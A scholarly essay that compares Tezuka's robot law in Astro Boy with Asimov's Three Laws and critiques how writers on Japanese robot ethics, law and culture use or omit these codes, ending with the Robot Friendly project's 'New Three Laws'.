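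Whether Tezuka's code is harsher than Asimov's depends on the version and on what counts as harsh. Okumura's best evidence is the punishment in the thirteen-article version, but that version also gives robots a limited right to freedom. The Three Laws contain neither. The ten-law list states no punishments, so the case for its harshness has to rest on the number of restrictions and the rule about scrapped robots. Robertson's case depends just as heavily on the ten-law list, since the articles that Okumura quotes do not mention fathers or families. To some extent, then, Okumura and Robertson are describing different texts.

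Okumura's own example counts against his argument about obedience. After Andrew has won his freedom, two strangers order him to take off his clothes and discuss taking him apart. Although he is far stronger than they are, the Second Law still requires him to obey. Nothing in the ten-law list or the articles Okumura quotes would clearly oblige Atom to do the same.

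## How writers on Japanese robot ethics use the laws

Krebs, Robertson and Okumura are among the few writers on Japanese robot ethics who discuss the robot law itself. Many more refer to Atom as a symbol of Japan's friendliness towards robots without mentioning the law he lives under, while several legal scholars and a recent set of guidelines start from Asimov. Leaving out the robot law makes Atom look like much better evidence that Japan accepts robots easily.

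### The animism explanation

Tezuka gave a well-known explanation of why Japanese people accept robots. Foreign reporters often asked him why the robot industry had advanced so far in Japan, and he would answer that robots suited a Japanese way of thinking. He wrote that the Japanese had since ancient times seen personality in mountains, rivers, grass and trees, and had loved them as the equals of human beings. He suggested that they therefore saw a personality or spirit in robots too, although they knew a robot was a lifeless clockwork doll. Minqiao Sun (2021), in *近現代日本の大衆文化における「ロボット」の表現研究* ("A study of representations of the robot in modern Japanese popular culture"), quotes the passage to disagree with it.

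Joi Ito (not the historian Kenji Ito) gives the popular form of the explanation in his MIT Media Lab essay *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*. He quotes Tezuka as saying that robots in Japan meet "no resistance, simply quiet acceptance". He recalls a meeting in the late 1980s at which a Japanese professor credited this acceptance to Shinto, in which spirits live in rocks, tools, homes and empty spaces. The professor showed a picture of a Japanese factory robot that wore a cap and had a name, and contrasted it with the Luddites, who smashed automated looms in nineteenth-century England. Joi Ito himself suggests that Western societies, which kept slaves on an industrial scale and feared that the slaves would overthrow them, may now extend that fear to robots.

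The Luddite example does not support the professor very well, because the Luddites and Japanese workers differed in job security as well as in religion. By his own account, the looms were eliminating the Luddites' jobs. Krebs, drawing on Schodt, reports that lifelong employment, cooperative unions and full employment gave Japanese workers little reason to fear for their jobs when firms brought in industrial robots in the 1980s, and that workers could often move to more skilled tasks. Joi Ito also calls Shinto the official national religion of Japan, which it has not been since the occupation.

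*Astro Boy* itself is evidence against his suggestion about slavery. In the stories, humans sell Atom to a circus, keep robot slaves under a theme park and face an armed robot revolt, so a Japanese author could evidently imagine the fear of an uprising without a Western history of slavery. The stories are also hard to reconcile with Tezuka's own explanation, since many people in his future Japan do not quietly accept robots. Perhaps Tezuka saw no conflict because he was writing about discrimination among humans, but then *Astro Boy* is poor evidence of how Japanese people feel about machines.

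Sun objects on historical grounds. She traces robots in Japanese popular culture from 1924, when a Tokyo theatre staged *R.U.R.*, to 1951, when Atom first appeared, and finds that they were not always friendly. The first robots Japanese audiences saw were artificial creatures of flesh. Through repeated misreadings in the press, the word came to mean a machine, and the machine came to stand for science. Sun cites the historian Haruki Inoue, who dates the peak of a robot craze to 1931 and describes how writers then began to imagine robots as remote-controlled weapons. She finds an aversion to mechanical bodies even in some of Tezuka's earliest manga. An ancient and constant habit of mind would not explain these changes, and Sun concludes that Japanese society developed its fondness for robots as it modernised.

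A defender of the animism explanation could reply that the old tradition made friendliness toward robots possible and modern conditions brought it out. This is more plausible than what Tezuka said, but it is a much weaker claim and still needs evidence that animism contributed. Sun accepts that there is a difference to explain. She sees hardly any wariness in Japanese robots from Atom to Sony's robot dog AIBO, and she takes Asimov's insistence that a robot is merely an artifact as a sign of unease. Okumura's doubts go further, since he questions whether the two cultures differed much.

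Other critics have asked who benefits from the explanation. *Living with Robots, Life with Robots* (Gray, 2026), a Stanford master's thesis based on fieldwork in Japan, summarises two of them. Selma Šabanović (2014) showed that robotics researchers construct stories of Japanese uniqueness and base their work on them. Mateja Kovacic (2018) traced how companies and the government produced a national robot culture by tying robots to Japanese manufacturing and giving them a cultural ancestry. Gray describes a recent example from the 2025 Expo in Osaka, where a pavilion designed under the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro began with *haniwa*, the clay figures that people placed around burial mounds some 1,500 years ago, and presented androids as their descendants.

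People who talk about spirits may still be sincere. A researcher at Waseda University told Gray that "consciously or unconsciously, we feel something like a spirit" in robots. Gray treats such remarks as particular people's explanations of their own work, which seems right. They are good evidence of how those engineers think but only weak support for claims about Japan as a whole.

One of Gray's interviews also undermines the simple contrast with the West. An elderly man in Tokyo, who volunteers to promote life with robots and says he could not live without his small companion robot, admitted fearing that humanoid robots might one day conquer humanity. Asimov called this kind of fear the Frankenstein complex. The man feels safe with his own robot because it depends on him.

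### Atom without the robot law

Engineers and executives have often credited Atom with inspiring their careers or with the public's goodwill toward robots. Krebs collects several such statements. Ryoza Kato of Toa University speaks of a "Mighty Atom Generation" that grew up on the comics and thought it would be fun to build something that walks. Minoru Asada of Osaka University says he builds robots because Atom made him curious about what human beings are. The science journalist Takashi Tachibana claims that Japanese workers raised few objections to industrial robots thanks to *Astro Boy*. Control Design's interview with Hiroshi Fujiwara, the executive director of the Japan Robot Association, also refers to the character in its title, *From Astro Boy to the Engelberger Award*.

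Kato and Asada are reliable sources on their own motives. Tachibana's claim is much harder to test, because job security would have had the same effect on the workers. Atom was also not typical of the robots that Japanese readers knew. Krebs cites a 1981 survey in which giant robot stories, usually about remote-controlled machines, made up 73 per cent of robot works. Toyota's engineers took the idea for their walking machine i-foot from *Gundam*, a series about fighting machines with human pilots. A machine with a pilot needs no robot law, and its popularity is little evidence of whether people would accept a robot with a will of its own.

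The most ambitious use of Atom was the Atom Project, a proposal to spend three decades and a great deal of public money on a robot with the mental, physical and emotional abilities of a five-year-old child. Mitsuo Kawato, who directed a neuroscience laboratory near Kyoto, compared it to the Apollo programme. Krebs remarks that the plan does not explain why anyone should build such a robot. In the manga, Tenma builds Atom to replace his dead son, but tires of him because he does not grow. A robot designed to have the abilities of a five-year-old might disappoint its owners in the same way.

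### Krebs on the limits of rules

Krebs's paper in the *International Review of Information Ethics* is unusual in discussing the laws themselves. He concludes from the stories in which robots break them that rigid rules cannot cover every ordinary situation, let alone exceptional ones, and that a robot can become autonomous only by overcoming such rules and any central control. He therefore uses Tezuka's laws as an example of how rules fail, much as Asimov's readers have used the Three Laws.

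Krebs concludes that no simple program code could capture all these situations. This is sound, but the robot law is an odd illustration of it, because the rule that Atom breaks when he leaves the country to rescue Ochanomizu is a statute, not program code. Human laws also fail to cover every situation, and legislators and courts deal with this by allowing exceptions for emergencies. Atom's secret journey shows that the travel rule is badly drafted, but not that a programmer could never write a better one.

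Krebs is more interesting on the duties of engineers. He sees "The Ghost Machine" as raising the question of whether scientists should keep robot technology from governments that fall short in democracy and civil rights. He then compares this with Japanese robotics in his own day. One developer of the robot suit HAL-3 wanted to restrict it to civil use, while the Japan Robot Association complained in 2001 that Japan did too little arms research in robotics. The ten laws don't help with this problem because they all govern robots rather than the people who make them.

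He concludes that the real conflicts in Tezuka's stories are between the developers and users of robots, not between robots and humans. That is hard to reconcile with his own examples. In one, a human opposition group tries to seize power after voters elect a robot president, and in "Mad Machine" humans threaten chaos over a robots' day off. Tezuka also said the series was about misunderstandings between humans and robots.

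Krebs also describes a detective named Homespun, whom surgeons turn into a robot over several operations. Homespun protests at first but later accepts the change, and Krebs takes the story to mean that humans and robots are fundamentally alike. The story also exposes a gap in the ten-law list, which doesn't define a robot. Homespun would presumably need permission to go abroad after one of the operations, but the list doesn't specify which one.

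### Robots on the family register

Robertson uses the laws politically. Besides kinship, she discusses the *koseki*, the family register that records legal membership of a Japanese household, and who can belong to the nation. She reports that surveys suggest Japanese people are more comfortable living and working with robots than with foreign carers and migrant workers, and that some roboticists and politicians support giving robots citizenship.

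*Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, Shibe and Tebble's review of Robertson's 2018 book of the same name, explains how she connects this to government policy. In 2007 Prime Minister Shinzō Abe's government published Innovation 25, a vision of Japan in 2025 in which humanoid robots live in families and relieve the shortage of labour and care. Robertson found similarities with wartime right-wing propaganda and called the plan "advanced technology in the service of traditionalism". Atom and two other robots, the cartoon cat Doraemon and the seal Paro, have received family registers or special residency permits, recognition that Japan refuses to foreigners and to Korean residents whose families have lived there for generations.

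Joi Ito mentions with pride that the city of Niiza, near Tokyo, has registered Atom as a resident, and he jokes that any non-Japanese person knows how hard this is. Robertson sees such gestures as evidence of exclusion.

Shibe and Tebble write that the rules on membership give robots "more civil rights than actual humans". Taken literally, this must be an exaggeration, because an entry in a city's register does not allow Atom to vote, claim a pension or go to court. Robertson's point is stronger as a criticism of officials, who welcome a cartoon character into the community while withholding full membership from people who live there. The reviewers praise the book but object that she generalises about "the Japanese" and focuses too much on the government.

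The robot laws support part of Robertson's argument, since the ten rules give robots a place at the bottom of something like a family. They give much less support to her claim that robots may gain civil status ahead of humans, because none of them gives a robot nationality, registration or any rights. A robot that needs permission to leave the country is closer to a resident without full citizenship than to a favoured citizen. Robertson would have to turn to the plots of Astro Boy for examples of robots with political rights.

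Jones (2018), a lawyer, makes more practical use of the *koseki* in *The Robot Koseki*, proposing it as a source of models for regulating robots. A single robot's actions usually result from the work of a manufacturer, a programmer, an owner and a user, and family law has long dealt with responsibility within a group. Jones suggests that the law might treat robots as "perpetual children". Under the American rule he cites, parents must take reasonable care to control a child if they can and know that it is necessary, but it is difficult to work out who a robot's parents are.

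In Tezuka's list, a robot's father is the human who made it, but the list gives him no duties. Jones's scheme identifies a parent so that someone is responsible for the damage a robot causes. Under that approach, a court might ask whether Tenma was still responsible for Atom after selling him, or whether the circus had taken over as parent. Jones also asks why robots should not be able to sue their owners, or at least have someone sue on their behalf, a right that could have helped Atom at the circus.

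### Asimov as the starting point

Jones observes that works on robot law, including Japanese ones, cite Asimov's Three Laws almost by reflex. His example is Susumu Hirano, a Japanese lawyer whose *ロボット法* (*Robotto-hō*, "Robot Law") starts with the Three Laws and the later Zeroth Law. Hirano begins with these American laws even though *Astro Boy* uses the same term, *Robotto-hō*, for its own robot legislation.

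Takato Natsui (2017), in *アシモフの原則の終焉* ("The end of Asimov's principles"), discusses Asimov's laws at length in order to reject them. He argues that law is a means of control, so it is pointless to make rules for things nobody can control. Engineers might manage to build in the First Law, since a machine that only thinks and never acts will injure nobody. But they cannot build in the Second, because no programmer can foresee every order that every kind of person might give. The Third Law has a similar problem. Natsui concludes that, for engineering purposes, the last two laws were unworkable from the start.

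Natsui overlooks the First Law's clause about inaction, which a machine that never acts would soon break. His example fits the ban on harm in the ten-law list better than it fits the First Law.

Natsui also imagines an artificial organism that looks human and believes it is human. It would never follow the Three Laws, because it would not think they applied to it. A statute avoids this problem, since people are subject to laws whatever they believe about themselves. But Natsui would not accept a statute for robots either. In his view, legal rules address human beings and the organisations they form. If someone lets a cleaning robot loose on a public road and it causes an accident, the owner should pay, and ordinary law can deal with most such cases. He assigns the remaining question, why only humans can have rights, to philosophy.

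*Astro Boy* is largely about that question, but Natsui does not mention it. He draws instead on fiction by Asimov, Philip K. Dick, James P. Hogan and William Gibson. He predicts that highly intelligent artificial organisms would sneer at the Three Laws because they would not accept principles that deny their own right to exist. This is close to the Blue Knight's case against the robot law. Natsui adds that such beings would probably impose three laws on humans instead. He mentions manga only in passing, when he remarks that many people would object to someone destroying a robot that looked like a popular manga or anime character, even in response to an attack by the robot. He attributes the objection to feeling and habit. Feeling and habit may also explain why Atom is so much more useful to robotics companies than the laws he lives under.

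Nobuhiko Baba (2007) passes over Tezuka's laws even when writing about *Pluto*, a remake of an *Astro Boy* story. He names Tezuka's story as the source but compares the remake with Asimov's Three Laws. He writes that those laws express a view of machines as convenient tools, while *Pluto* goes beyond them by portraying a society in which humans and robots live together. Its robots have families, nightmares and a fear of death. One robot, Hercules, discovers the intent to kill when he sees mountains of robot corpses in a war. This leads him to sympathise with others, and he can no longer destroy his opponents.

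Baba's reading of Hercules is persuasive, and it suggests a morality that comes from experience rather than from rules. But Baba's comparison with Asimov makes the contrast too simple. *Pluto* has its own robot laws, and the first rule of Tezuka's ten-law list is that robots must serve humankind. If the Three Laws treat machines as tools, so does that rule. Comparing *Pluto* with Tezuka's list would have shown a Japanese author moving away from an older Japanese code, but it would have shown much less about Japan and the West.

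### From laws to promises

The same omission occurs in the most recent attempt in Japan to write new laws for robots. Tomomi Ota, who has lived with the humanoid robot Pepper since 2014, founded the grassroots project Robot Friendly. It gives shops and cafés a blue sticker to show that customers may bring their robots in. The post *Asimov's Laws Have Been Rewritten in Japan (again)* quotes Ota as saying that a robot-friendly society also includes the choice, after careful thought, not to accept robots.

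At the Osaka Expo in September 2025, the project presented its New Three Laws, which it prefers to call promises. People and robots are to respect each other's existence, act together as members of society, and learn and grow together. Gray reports that Ota and her co-author Rikiya Yamamoto derived the laws from 104 situations in public places, such as a robot entering a café or travelling by train with its owner. For each situation, they listed what the robot, its human partner, the staff and others should pay attention to, and then looked for patterns. They kept "Laws of Robotics" in their academic paper to mark the connection with Asimov.

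Gray's account of where the promises came from also starts with Asimov, then turns to AIBO. When Sony's engineers designed AIBO in the 1990s, they kept the ban on harm but replaced obedience with love for the owner and allowed the robot to say "nasty things" now and then. Robot Friendly then replaced love with mutual respect. Gray mentions neither Tezuka nor Atom in this history, although Tezuka's rules are older than AIBO and come from Japan. The elderly man Gray interviewed in Tokyo does credit anime with making robots seem like normal members of a household, but his example is Doraemon.

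Asimov's fame is probably enough to explain the omission of Tezuka's list. Leaving the list out also makes for a neater story, in which an American author demands obedience and Japanese designers gradually replace it with affection and respect. Tezuka's list would not fit that story, because it is a Japanese code that requires robots to serve.

The biggest difference between the promises and Tezuka's ten rules is who has to follow them. Tezuka's rules apply only to robots, while the promises apply, at least on paper, to both people and robots. Gray admits that today's companion robots cannot truly take part in society, and a machine that does not understand respect cannot promise it. For now, then, only humans can keep the promises.
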